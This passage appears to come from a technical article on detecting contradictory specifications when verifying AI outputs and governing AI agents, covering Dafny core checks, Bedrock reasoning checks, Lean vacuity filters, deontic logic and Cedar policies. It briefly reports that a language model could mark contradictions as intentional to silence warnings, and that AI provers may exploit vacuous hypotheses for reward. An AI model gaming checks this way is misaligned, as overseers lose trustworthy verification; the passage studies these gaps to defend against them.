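But sometimes both outcomes are possible. Take the customer with an erasure request and a legal hold again:

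| Goal | Minimal cores | Result of the core check |
|---|---|---|
| This payment is approved | The request, the hold and both rules | Alarm |
| The agent erases the data | The same four formulas, or the request, the erasure rule and the negated goal | Depends on which core the solver returns |
| The agent does not erase the data | The same four formulas, or the hold, the hold rule and the negated goal | Depends on which core the solver returns |

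The check catches the absurd approval of a payment. For the disputed action, however, the solver may find an ordinary proof that uses only one team's rule, which raises no alarm. It could prove in one query that the agent must erase the data and in another that it must not, and both proofs would pass. A verifier based on R has the same gap when it checks only whether Dana may export a file. Sending the solver only the rules and facts, without a goal, closes the gap because they are contradictory whatever the goal.

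The check can also miss a purely vacuous proof, because solvers don't guarantee that their cores are minimal. In the example about x, the set v₁, v₂, a is also contradictory. If the solver returned that set, the goal would seem to have played a part. The Verus proposal, perhaps unintentionally, includes a core that isn't minimal. In its example of a sound proof, the core contains the assumption that x is positive, although neither of the two assertions needs it.

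Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice, but they haven't measured it systematically. One precaution would be to remove the goal from the core and run the solver on the rest. If the result is still "unsat", the assumptions in the core are contradictory. This smoke test involves only a handful of formulas, so it should usually be fast.

An alarm, on the other hand, always means that the assumptions at that point are contradictory, but sometimes the programmer intended the contradiction. To prove a statement by contradiction in Dafny, the programmer writes a branch that assumes the opposite and shows that this contradicts the other assumptions. Dafny lets the programmer mark such an assertion as an intentional contradiction, which silences the warning. A language model that writes the program could add the same mark, so a developer who relies on the check should treat the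 mark with the same suspicion as "assume false".

### What the core check found in industrial code

Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, ran the check on four collections of Dafny code. Two are public Amazon libraries for encryption and for managing encryption keys and related material, one is a private project, and one is Dafny's standard library. In the table, a goal is one thing Dafny has to prove. The last column excludes warnings about redundant assumptions and assertions.

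| Project | Goals | Mean extra time | Median extra time | Failed proofs without and with the check | Warnings about contradictions or unreachable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | 2,122 | 40% | 1% | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Cryptographic materials library | 4,981 | 66% | 3% | 1 and 2 | 107 |
| Private project | 11,042 | 73% | −4% | 3 and 15 | 28 |
| Standard library | 4,647 | 20% | 6% | 0 and 7 | 30 |

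The means are high because of a few very hard proofs. Without the hardest and easiest 1%, the extra time is between 3% and 9%. So the check adds little time to most proofs, but it adds a lot to a few and occasionally makes the solver fail. When Tomb and Joshi shuffled and renamed parts of the queries over five runs, failures rose from 18 to 85 on the private project and from 13 to 42 on the standard library. They suggest breaking up the hardest proofs, which Dafny programmers have other reasons to do.

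The 168 warnings in the last column had these causes:

- 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms.
- 40 came from parts of proofs or specifications that covered impossible cases.
- 31 came from intentional proofs by contradiction.
- 17 came from "assume false", which programmers had written to skip a difficult proof.
- 9 came from tests in the running program for facts that Dafny had already proved.
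- 2 came from program code that no run could reach.

None of these categories covers accidentally contradictory contracts like the one in the Find example. Across nearly 23,000 goals, that is good evidence that such mistakes are rare in finished code by experienced Dafny programmers. The evidence is weaker for drafts, where a programmer may write a contradictory contract and fix it before finishing the code, and there is very little for specifications written by language models.

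Tomb and Joshi consider the contradiction in Dafny's axioms the most significant specification mistake they found. It concerned how Dafny represents newly created objects in memory, and Dafny's developers have since corrected it. All 69 warnings were in one project. The project's developers could have reviewed every line of their specification without finding the problem, because Dafny adds these axioms to the query automatically. A check therefore has to cover everything the solver receives, not only the written specification.

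Smoke testing worked on only one of the four collections, the private project, because Boogie's implementation failed on the others. On the private project, it produced 2,897 warnings, against 78 from the core check. Of those 78, 48 concern redundancy, which smoke testing doesn't look for, so the core check produced roughly 30 contradiction warnings to smoke testing's 2,897.

Many of the thousands of smoke warnings may come from assertions that Dafny creates in places no run can reach when it translates a program for Boogie, rather than from contradictions the core check missed. Tomb and Joshi's tool filters out several kinds of these assertions. The researchers didn't classify the smoke warnings, which refer to the translated code and were too numerous to go through. A developer would have the same difficulty. Smoke testing also took about 30% longer than verification with the core check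 and needed more than three times as much solver work.

### Checks on a chatbot's answers

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, includes a check that treats contradictions as a separate result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.) A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts formal rules from it. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver compares these with the rules. The main results are:

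| Result | Rules and premises | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Consistent | True in every situation that fits the rules and premises |
| INVALID | Consistent | False in every such situation |
| SATISFIABLE | Consistent | True in some and false in others |
| IMPOSSIBLE | Contradictory | No conclusion |

With only the first three results, a contradictory case would count as VALID and INVALID at once. Peer and Stabinger's insurance agent has only two results and approves the claim. Under Bedrock's scheme, a customer who says both that Alice was ill and that she wasn't would get IMPOSSIBLE. When Bedrock combines several findings about an answer, it ranks IMPOSSIBLE as worse than INVALID, so a VALID finding about another part of the answer doesn't hide the contradiction.

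A VALID finding also includes a scenario that makes the claims true. If that scenario satisfies the rules and premises too, it is direct evidence that they are consistent, and a company can keep it as a record.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of a conflict that affects only some employees. One rule makes every full-time employee eligible for leave, and another makes everyone with six months of service or less ineligible. A full-time employee with three months of service gets the result IMPOSSIBLE, but a part-time employee with three months gets an ordinary result. The service produces a quality report listing conflicting rules whenever it builds a policy, so the company can find the conflict before such an employee's case comes up. To detect conflicts like this one, the service must look for cases where the "if" parts of both rules are true.

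The same result can come from a mistake by the user or by the company. A user who says "I'm full-time and also part-time" has contradicted themselves, and AWS recommends that the application ask what they meant. If the premises are consistent, the rules are probably at fault, and the finding can list the ones that conflict. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the simplest case, a policy that says both that all employees get vacation days and that none do.

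A single rule can also cause trouble. If the service extracts "the employee is eligible for parental leave" as a plain fact, without an "if" part, it returns IMPOSSIBLE to anyone who mentions not being eligible. AWS therefore recommends conditional rules, but considers plain facts useful for limits such as "an account balance is never negative".

### Filters for AI-generated theorems

AI systems that prove mathematical theorems face the same problem. Most of them work in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's hypotheses can all be true, and if they can't, any conclusion can be correctly proved from them.

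*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a system that translated informal problems into Lean on a large scale, proved as many as it could, and trained on the results. It filtered out theorems with contradictory hypotheses using a smoke test, with a language model in place of the solver. It replaced each theorem's conclusion with "false" and discarded the theorem if the model could prove the new statement.

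The system also searched for a proof of each theorem and of its negation at the same time, to avoid wasting effort on false statements. That search doesn't replace the filter, because contradictory hypotheses make both the conclusion and its negation provable, and whichever proof the system finds first looks like a normal success.

Later projects have applied similar tests to theorems already in use. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. One checker looks for hypotheses that can't all be true. The checkers found and formally proved 398 defects, counting copies of the same problem separately. Of these, 199 were unsound axioms and 79 were theorems with a counterexample, which leaves about 120 for contradictory hypotheses and all other defects.

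Their example of contradictory hypotheses comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. One theorem was meant to specify that N is the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the shortest shift that leaves it unchanged. Its author wrote that no number below N is a period, but zero is below N, and shifting a sequence by zero always leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, so a prover could get credit for the problem with a trivial proof. Changing "no number" to "no positive number" would have removed the contradiction.

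Training can make such mistakes more harmful. A system rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for finding a contradiction in the hypotheses, which is often easier than solving the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained in this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They also point out that AI provers have helped find vacuous hypotheses, because a suspiciously easy proof draws attention to them.

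*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adapts the idea behind the core check to Lean, where proofs don't come with an unsatisfiable core. Once a theorem has a proof, the tool replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion.

They added this check after finding a mistake in their own translation of a reference work on mathematical functions. The theorem concerned a function's zeros in one quarter of the complex plane, which the reference work lists by distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part, so the first zero had to have the smallest real part. But the function has zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none has the smallest real part and no such list exists.

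The language models that Mei and Douglas used as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all accepted the translation as faithful. A person could easily have done the same, since ordering zeros by their real part sounds harmless and seeing the contradiction takes some knowledge of the function. The replacement test didn't require that knowledge because the proof had already derived the contradiction.

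But the test needs a finished proof, so the researchers couldn't run it on two of the three outside collections they examined. For those two, they could only check whether a standard one-line proof was enough, which often means only that the theorem is easy. Across the three collections, 21 of the 39 warnings from their vacuity checks were false alarms.

An AI system can also look for defects before anyone has a proof. In the project described in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), one AI agent starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope, and tries to show it. Where possible, it writes the counterexample in Lean, and another program reruns it before anyone changes the statement. According to the paper, failing to find a counterexample is not evidence that the statement is true. *Lean-GAP* (2026) uses a simpler method, a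 list of eleven suspicious patterns, such as a theorem whose conclusion is just "true". Most of these patterns concern empty conclusions, so they would not detect the contradictory list of zeros.

### Undecidable cases and consistent mistakes

No program can decide, for every set of assumptions with general axioms, whether the set is consistent. The same is true for equations between whole numbers that involve multiplication. Suppose a specification assumes that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, that n is greater than 2, and that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. These assumptions are contradictory, but proving this took mathematicians more than 350 years. A solver will probably return "unknown", and a smoke test will give no warning.

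In practice, a solver that can't refute the assumptions during the check usually can't do so during verification either, so it can't use a contradiction in them to approve a bad output. The danger comes when verification uses a stronger prover than the check did, or gives the prover more time. A system that checks assumptions with a quick solver and then lets a language model search for proofs in a mathematical library has this weakness, because the library may contain the theorem that exposes the contradiction. The replacement test and the core check avoid the problem by examining the proof that the stronger prover produced.

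Removing a contradiction can make a specification consistent but wrong. AWS suggests merging the two conflicting rules about leave into a single rule that a full-time employee with more than six months of service is eligible. The merged policy is consistent, but a conditional doesn't constrain cases where its "if" part is false, so the policy no longer implies that an employee with three months of service is *not* eligible. If the chatbot tells that employee that they can take leave, the result is now SATISFIABLE instead of IMPOSSIBLE, and one response AWS allows is to show the answer with a caveat.

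The slip is easy to make. AWS gives the example of a policy granting parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and says that promising leave to someone with three months of service would be INVALID. That is correct only if the formal rule also denies leave to everyone else. The company can keep both requirements by adding "more than six months of service" to the first rule and leaving the second unchanged. The new employee's answer is then INVALID, as the company presumably intended.

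## Reaching a verdict when safety rules conflict

In a logic that blocks explosion, a conflict about erasing data can't be used to prove that an unrelated payment is allowed, but the conflict itself remains. When a customer has both an erasure request and a legal hold, the agent will either erase the data or keep them. A verifier that reports a proof of each doesn't help the agent choose, so there must also be a way to determine which rule gives way.

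### How conflicting obligations make everything obligatory

So far, the two rules have been statements about what the agent does. A company might instead write them as obligations: the agent ought to erase the data, and the agent ought not to erase the data. This doesn't avoid explosion in standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, even though two such obligations seem able to hold together, as when people make promises that they can't all keep. The statements "the agent erases the data" and "the agent does not erase the data", by contrast, can't both be true.

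Write OA for "it ought to be that A". In the usual semantics, OA is true if A holds in all the best alternatives. One axiom states that obligations never conflict, so any conflict contradicts the axiom and everything follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains why removing that axiom isn't enough:

1. The agent ought to erase the data. (from the request)
2. The agent ought not to erase the data. (from the hold)
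3. The agent ought to erase the data and not erase them. (aggregation: two obligations combine into an obligation to do both)
4. "The agent erases the data and does not erase them" entails "the agent approves this payment". (classical explosion)
5. So the agent ought to approve this payment. (inheritance: whatever an obligatory thing entails is obligatory too)

Step 5 extends classical explosion to obligations. The semantics gives the same result. If the agent erases the data in every best alternative and in none of them, there are no best alternatives. Any statement is then true in all of them, just as any neural network passes verification when the input region is empty.

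The logician Lou Goble has developed several logics that avoid this. According to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), he requires such a logic to treat conflicts as consistent, keep them from making everything obligatory, and still capture our intuitions about obligation. The last requirement is the hardest to meet.

Goble's logic P rejects step 3. The agent ought to erase the data and ought not to erase them, but has no obligation to do both. Lewis's proof still works inside the "ought" under the less drastic rule that obligations combine whenever the agent could fulfil both. From "the agent ought to erase the data", inheritance gives "the agent ought to erase the data or approve this payment". The agent can fulfil both this obligation and the obligation not to erase the data, by keeping the data and approving the payment, so the two combine. Together they entail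 that the agent approves the payment, so inheritance makes approving it obligatory.

Goble's DPM logics restrict inheritance instead. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) explains that in these logics an obligation to do A extends to what A entails only if A is permitted, meaning that there is no obligation not to do A. Because the hold forbids erasing the data, the duty to erase it no longer implies a duty to "erase the data or approve this payment". The contradictory obligation in step 3 doesn't extend to what it entails either, because doing the impossible is never permitted.

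These repairs also block good inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. This person also ought to visit Tom and ought, if they visit Tom, to hand him a letter. It should follow that they ought to hand him the letter. But P can't combine the two obligations about Tom, the DPM logics need an extra premise about what is permitted, and a paraconsistent logic usually lacks disjunctive syllogism.

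In the DPM logics, the user can add the missing permission by hand. Strasser and colleagues point out that this is risky because the added permission may contradict a hidden obligation in the rules, which would bring explosion back. They propose logics that treat every obligation as free of conflict until a proof shows otherwise. If the premises contain no conflict, these logics give the same conclusions as standard deontic logic. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte take a similar approach to P in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*.

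Smaller explosions can remain in a logic for years. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found one in a system that José Carmo and Andrew Jones published in 2022 after 25 years of revisions. In that system, if a student can't get an A, an acceptable grade such as a C becomes obligatory. In one of the paraconsistent logics that *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) examines, explosion returns if "forbidden" is defined with classical negation.

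Even when these logics work as intended, they leave the agent with a duty to erase the data and a duty not to.

### Dropping as few rules as possible

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that rules aren't true or false. People comply with them or break them. Input/output logic therefore represents a rule as a pair (a, x), where a is a situation and x is what the rule requires in it. In the simplest version, a program finds the obligations in a case as follows:

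1. It derives the classical consequences of the facts.
2. It collects x from every rule whose a is among those consequences.
3. It derives the classical consequences of everything it has collected.

The account agent's rules become (request, erase) and (hold, don't erase), and we add a third, (request, acknowledge the request). In R, the hold proved that there was no request, but it no longer does because a pair can't be contraposed. The last step still uses classical logic, though, so explosion remains.

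Makinson and van der Torre therefore add a consistency constraint. They look for sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts and which are maximal, meaning that adding any other rule would destroy the consistency. There are two such sets for a customer with both a request and a hold:

| Rules kept | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Erasure rule, acknowledgement rule | Erase the data, acknowledge the request |
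| Hold rule, acknowledgement rule | Keep the data, acknowledge the request |

A cautious reasoner accepts only what every maximal set requires, which here is the acknowledgement. A bold reasoner accepts whatever at least one set requires, so it accepts erasing the data and also accepts keeping them. Neither accepts the payment, because no single set requires it.

A bold verifier would approve whichever of the two actions the agent proposed. This leaves the choice to the agent, and an erasure can't be undone. A cautious verifier would endorse neither action, which doesn't settle the case but is a good reason to refer it to a person. The number of sets also doubles with each independent conflict of this kind, so ten conflicts produce 1,024 sets. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates input/output reasoning into problems that an ordinary SAT solver can handle.

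The same method can handle rules written as material conditionals, but then the facts need to be protected from removal. The request, the hold and the two rules are four statements, and dropping any one of them restores consistency. Two of the four maximal consistent sets keep both rules and discard a fact. A verifier that chose the set without the hold would resolve the conflict by assuming that the legal hold doesn't exist.

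The outcome also depends on how the rules are divided, which Makinson and van der Torre list among their doubts about the method. Their example is a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. Suppose it has a dog. The ban on fences and dogs conflicts with this fact, so the method drops the whole ban, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign. If fences and dogs have separate bans, the method drops only the ban on dogs. The ban on fences then conflicts with the rule that requires a fence, so there is no longer a single answer. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every rule as finely as possible, but remark that this looks "suspiciously like hacking".

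### Ranking the rules

Most people would break a lunch appointment to take a choking child to hospital, because one obligation outranks the other. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, an updated version of a 1992 paper, shows how to reason with such a ranking. The reasoner works down from the highest-ranked premise, keeping each premise only if it is consistent with those already kept. If the ranking is incomplete, the reasoner repeats this for every complete ranking that agrees with it and accepts only the conclusions that all of them support.

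If the facts rank first, the hold rule second and the erasure rule third, the agent must keep the data. If nobody has ranked the two rules, both orders count, and the result is again the cautious one.

Roos ranks premises by reliability. In daylight, for example, sight is more reliable than hearing for locating an object. A company has to rank its safety rules by importance instead, and evidence about the reliability of their sources can't settle that ranking. The privacy team and the legal team will probably each put their own rule first, so somebody with authority over both has to set the ranking.

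A sensible ranking can still produce a terrible verdict. Suppose a customer has requested erasure, the data are under a hold, and a court has ordered the company to disclose them. The rules, with the most important first, are:

1. If a court orders disclosure, the agent sends the data to the court.
2. If there is a hold, the agent neither erases the data nor sends them to anyone.
3. If the user requests erasure, the agent erases the data.

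The verifier keeps the disclosure rule and skips the hold rule, which forbids both sending and erasing the data. Nothing now conflicts with the erasure rule, so the verifier keeps that too, and the agent sends the data to the court and then erases them. Roos gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which a premise is restored because a stronger premise has removed the one that excluded it. Roos considers this result correct, and it may well be for unreliable information, but it is disastrous for the company. The company could have avoided it by writing the bans on sending and erasing as separate rules.

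### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

All these methods treat a rule as either kept or broken. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, that also measures how badly a car breaks each rule.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit, the number might be how long the car spends above 45 km/h. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy the car transfers to them, so that a car unable to avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

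The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the ranking is a single list, this means comparing outcomes on the top rule first and using each lower rule only to break ties. Minimum-violation planning uses this comparison to search for the path that breaks the rules least.

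Suppose the account agent's customer has 1,000 records and the legal hold covers 40 of them. The agent has three options:

| Option | Held records destroyed | Records still stored despite the request |
|---|---|---|
| Erase everything | 40 | 0 |
| Erase the 960 records not under the hold | 0 | 40 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent erases only the 960 records if the hold rule ranks higher, and everything if the erasure rule does. Even without a ranking, erasing the 960 records is better than keeping everything, because it complies with the hold equally well and with the erasure request more fully. The all-or-nothing methods would miss this compromise if their rules were written only in terms of "the data".

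Censi and colleagues do not class any specification as impossible, because a car must choose the least bad outcome even when every outcome is bad. A rulebook with a complete ranking therefore gives a verdict even when a shield would permit no action. This verdict guarantees only that no available option is better according to the rulebook, not that the chosen option is safe.

The verdict then depends on the ranking. In one of their examples, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve into the opposite lane and hit an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. In another example, the car can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank staying in the lane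 against leaving enough room, it doesn't determine which option is better.

According to Censi and colleagues, national regulations based on public debate would ideally set the main priorities, and developers would complete the ranking. They add that developers can learn some of the priorities from data. Rulebooks are also awkward to extend, because only a new rule ranked below all the others is certain to preserve the existing order of outcomes. A new safety rule usually belongs near the top, where it may change verdicts that somebody has already checked.

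### When "forbid" always wins

A simpler solution is to use the same priority in every conflict. Cedar, an open-source AWS language for deciding who may do what, has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid". It allows a request only if at least one permit matches and no forbid does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). If no rule matches, it refuses the request.

The account agent's rules might look like this in Cedar:

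```
permit(principal, action == Action::"EraseData", resource)
when { resource.erasureRequested };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"EraseData", resource)
when { resource.legalHold };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here the agent, and the resource is the customer's data. If a customer has both an erasure request and a hold, both rules match and Cedar refuses the erasure. Explosion can't occur, because Cedar evaluates each rule separately and doesn't derive anything from them, so a permit and a forbid can both match without contradiction. A rule whose own condition is contradictory never matches, which leads to needless refusals if the rule is a permit and leaves the data unprotected if it is a forbid.

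AWS now uses this scheme for AI agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against the company's rules. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them to Cedar. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes an AI system that writes Cedar rules with guidance from a verifier.

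A Cedar rule can't refer to what the agent did earlier, so AWS has released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A Dogwood rule could, for example, forbid the agent from erasing data unless it has already checked for a hold. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that forbid still overrides permit in Dogwood.

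The fixed priority makes decisions predictable, and the order of the rules doesn't affect them. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of Cedar's design. They also translate rules into formulas that an SMT solver can always decide, at least in principle, and in their tests this took 75 milliseconds on average. Their example checks whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. A company could use the same check to look for conflicts by comparing its rules with and without a particular forbid. If the two sets differ on a request, a permit allows that request and the forbid blocks it.

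Missing data can make Cedar allow an action that a rule was meant to forbid. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error when it evaluates a request. Suppose some old customer records have no "legalHold" field. The forbid above then produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the permit lets the agent erase the data. Cedar's validator would warn about this if the company had declared the field optional. A safer rule forbids erasure unless the field exists and is false. The more obvious correction, "forbid if the field exists and is true", would still allow the erasure, because it doesn't match records without the field.

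Cedar doesn't require anyone to rank the rules, but people still rank them when they decide which to write as forbids. A permit can't override a forbid, however specific or urgent the permit is, so anyone who can add a forbid has a veto, and any exception has to be written into the forbid itself.

| Method | Verdict on a customer with a request and a hold | Who sets the priority | Guarantee | Main weakness |
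|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reasoning | None | Nobody | Every maximal set supports each conclusion | No answer on the disputed action |
| Bold reasoning | Approves either action | The agent, by what it proposes | Some maximal set supports each approval | May approve an irreversible mistake |
| Ranked rules | Keep the data, if the hold ranks higher | Somebody with authority over both teams | No rule gives way to a lower-ranked one | Drops a rule's good parts with its bad ones |
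| Rulebook | Erase only the records not under the hold, if the hold ranks higher | Regulators, then developers | No available option ranks higher | Depends on the violation measures and the ranking |
| Cedar | Refuse to erase | Cedar's designers, and whoever writes the forbids | No call goes through if a forbid matches | A refusal may itself cause harm |

### When refusing causes the harm

Cedar can allow or refuse a tool call, but it can't require one. "The agent must erase data on request" becomes "the agent may erase data on request", so an agent that never erased anything would never break a Cedar rule. Refusing a call is safe only if not making the call is safe.

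For the customer under a legal hold, refusing to erase the data protects the records. But suppose the company's system automatically deletes data on the night after a request, and the agent has a tool that suspends the deletion. The legal team permits the agent to suspend deletion when there is a hold. The privacy team forbids anyone to suspend deletion after a customer has requested erasure. Both rules apply, the prohibition overrides the permission, and the system destroys the records that the court needs. The teams' aims and the rule for settling conflicts are the same as before, but keeping the data now requires a tool call.

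The same problem can affect an emergency stop. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives a single forbid policy that blocks every tool call through the gateway during an incident. This is useful if the agent is doing damage, but if the agent has switched off an alarm for a test, the policy also blocks the call to switch it back on, and the alarm stays off.

A rulebook handles these cases better because it compares doing nothing with the other options and counts the rules that doing nothing would violate. With Cedar, the people who write the rules have to consider, for each tool, what would happen if Cedar refused every call to it. The privacy team could then save the records by adding "unless there is a legal hold" to its ban on suspending deletion, but it would have to know about the legal team's rule. AWS also offers a mode that logs what the rules would decide without enforcing them. This could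 reveal harmful refusals early, but only if the trial includes a customer with both a request and a hold.
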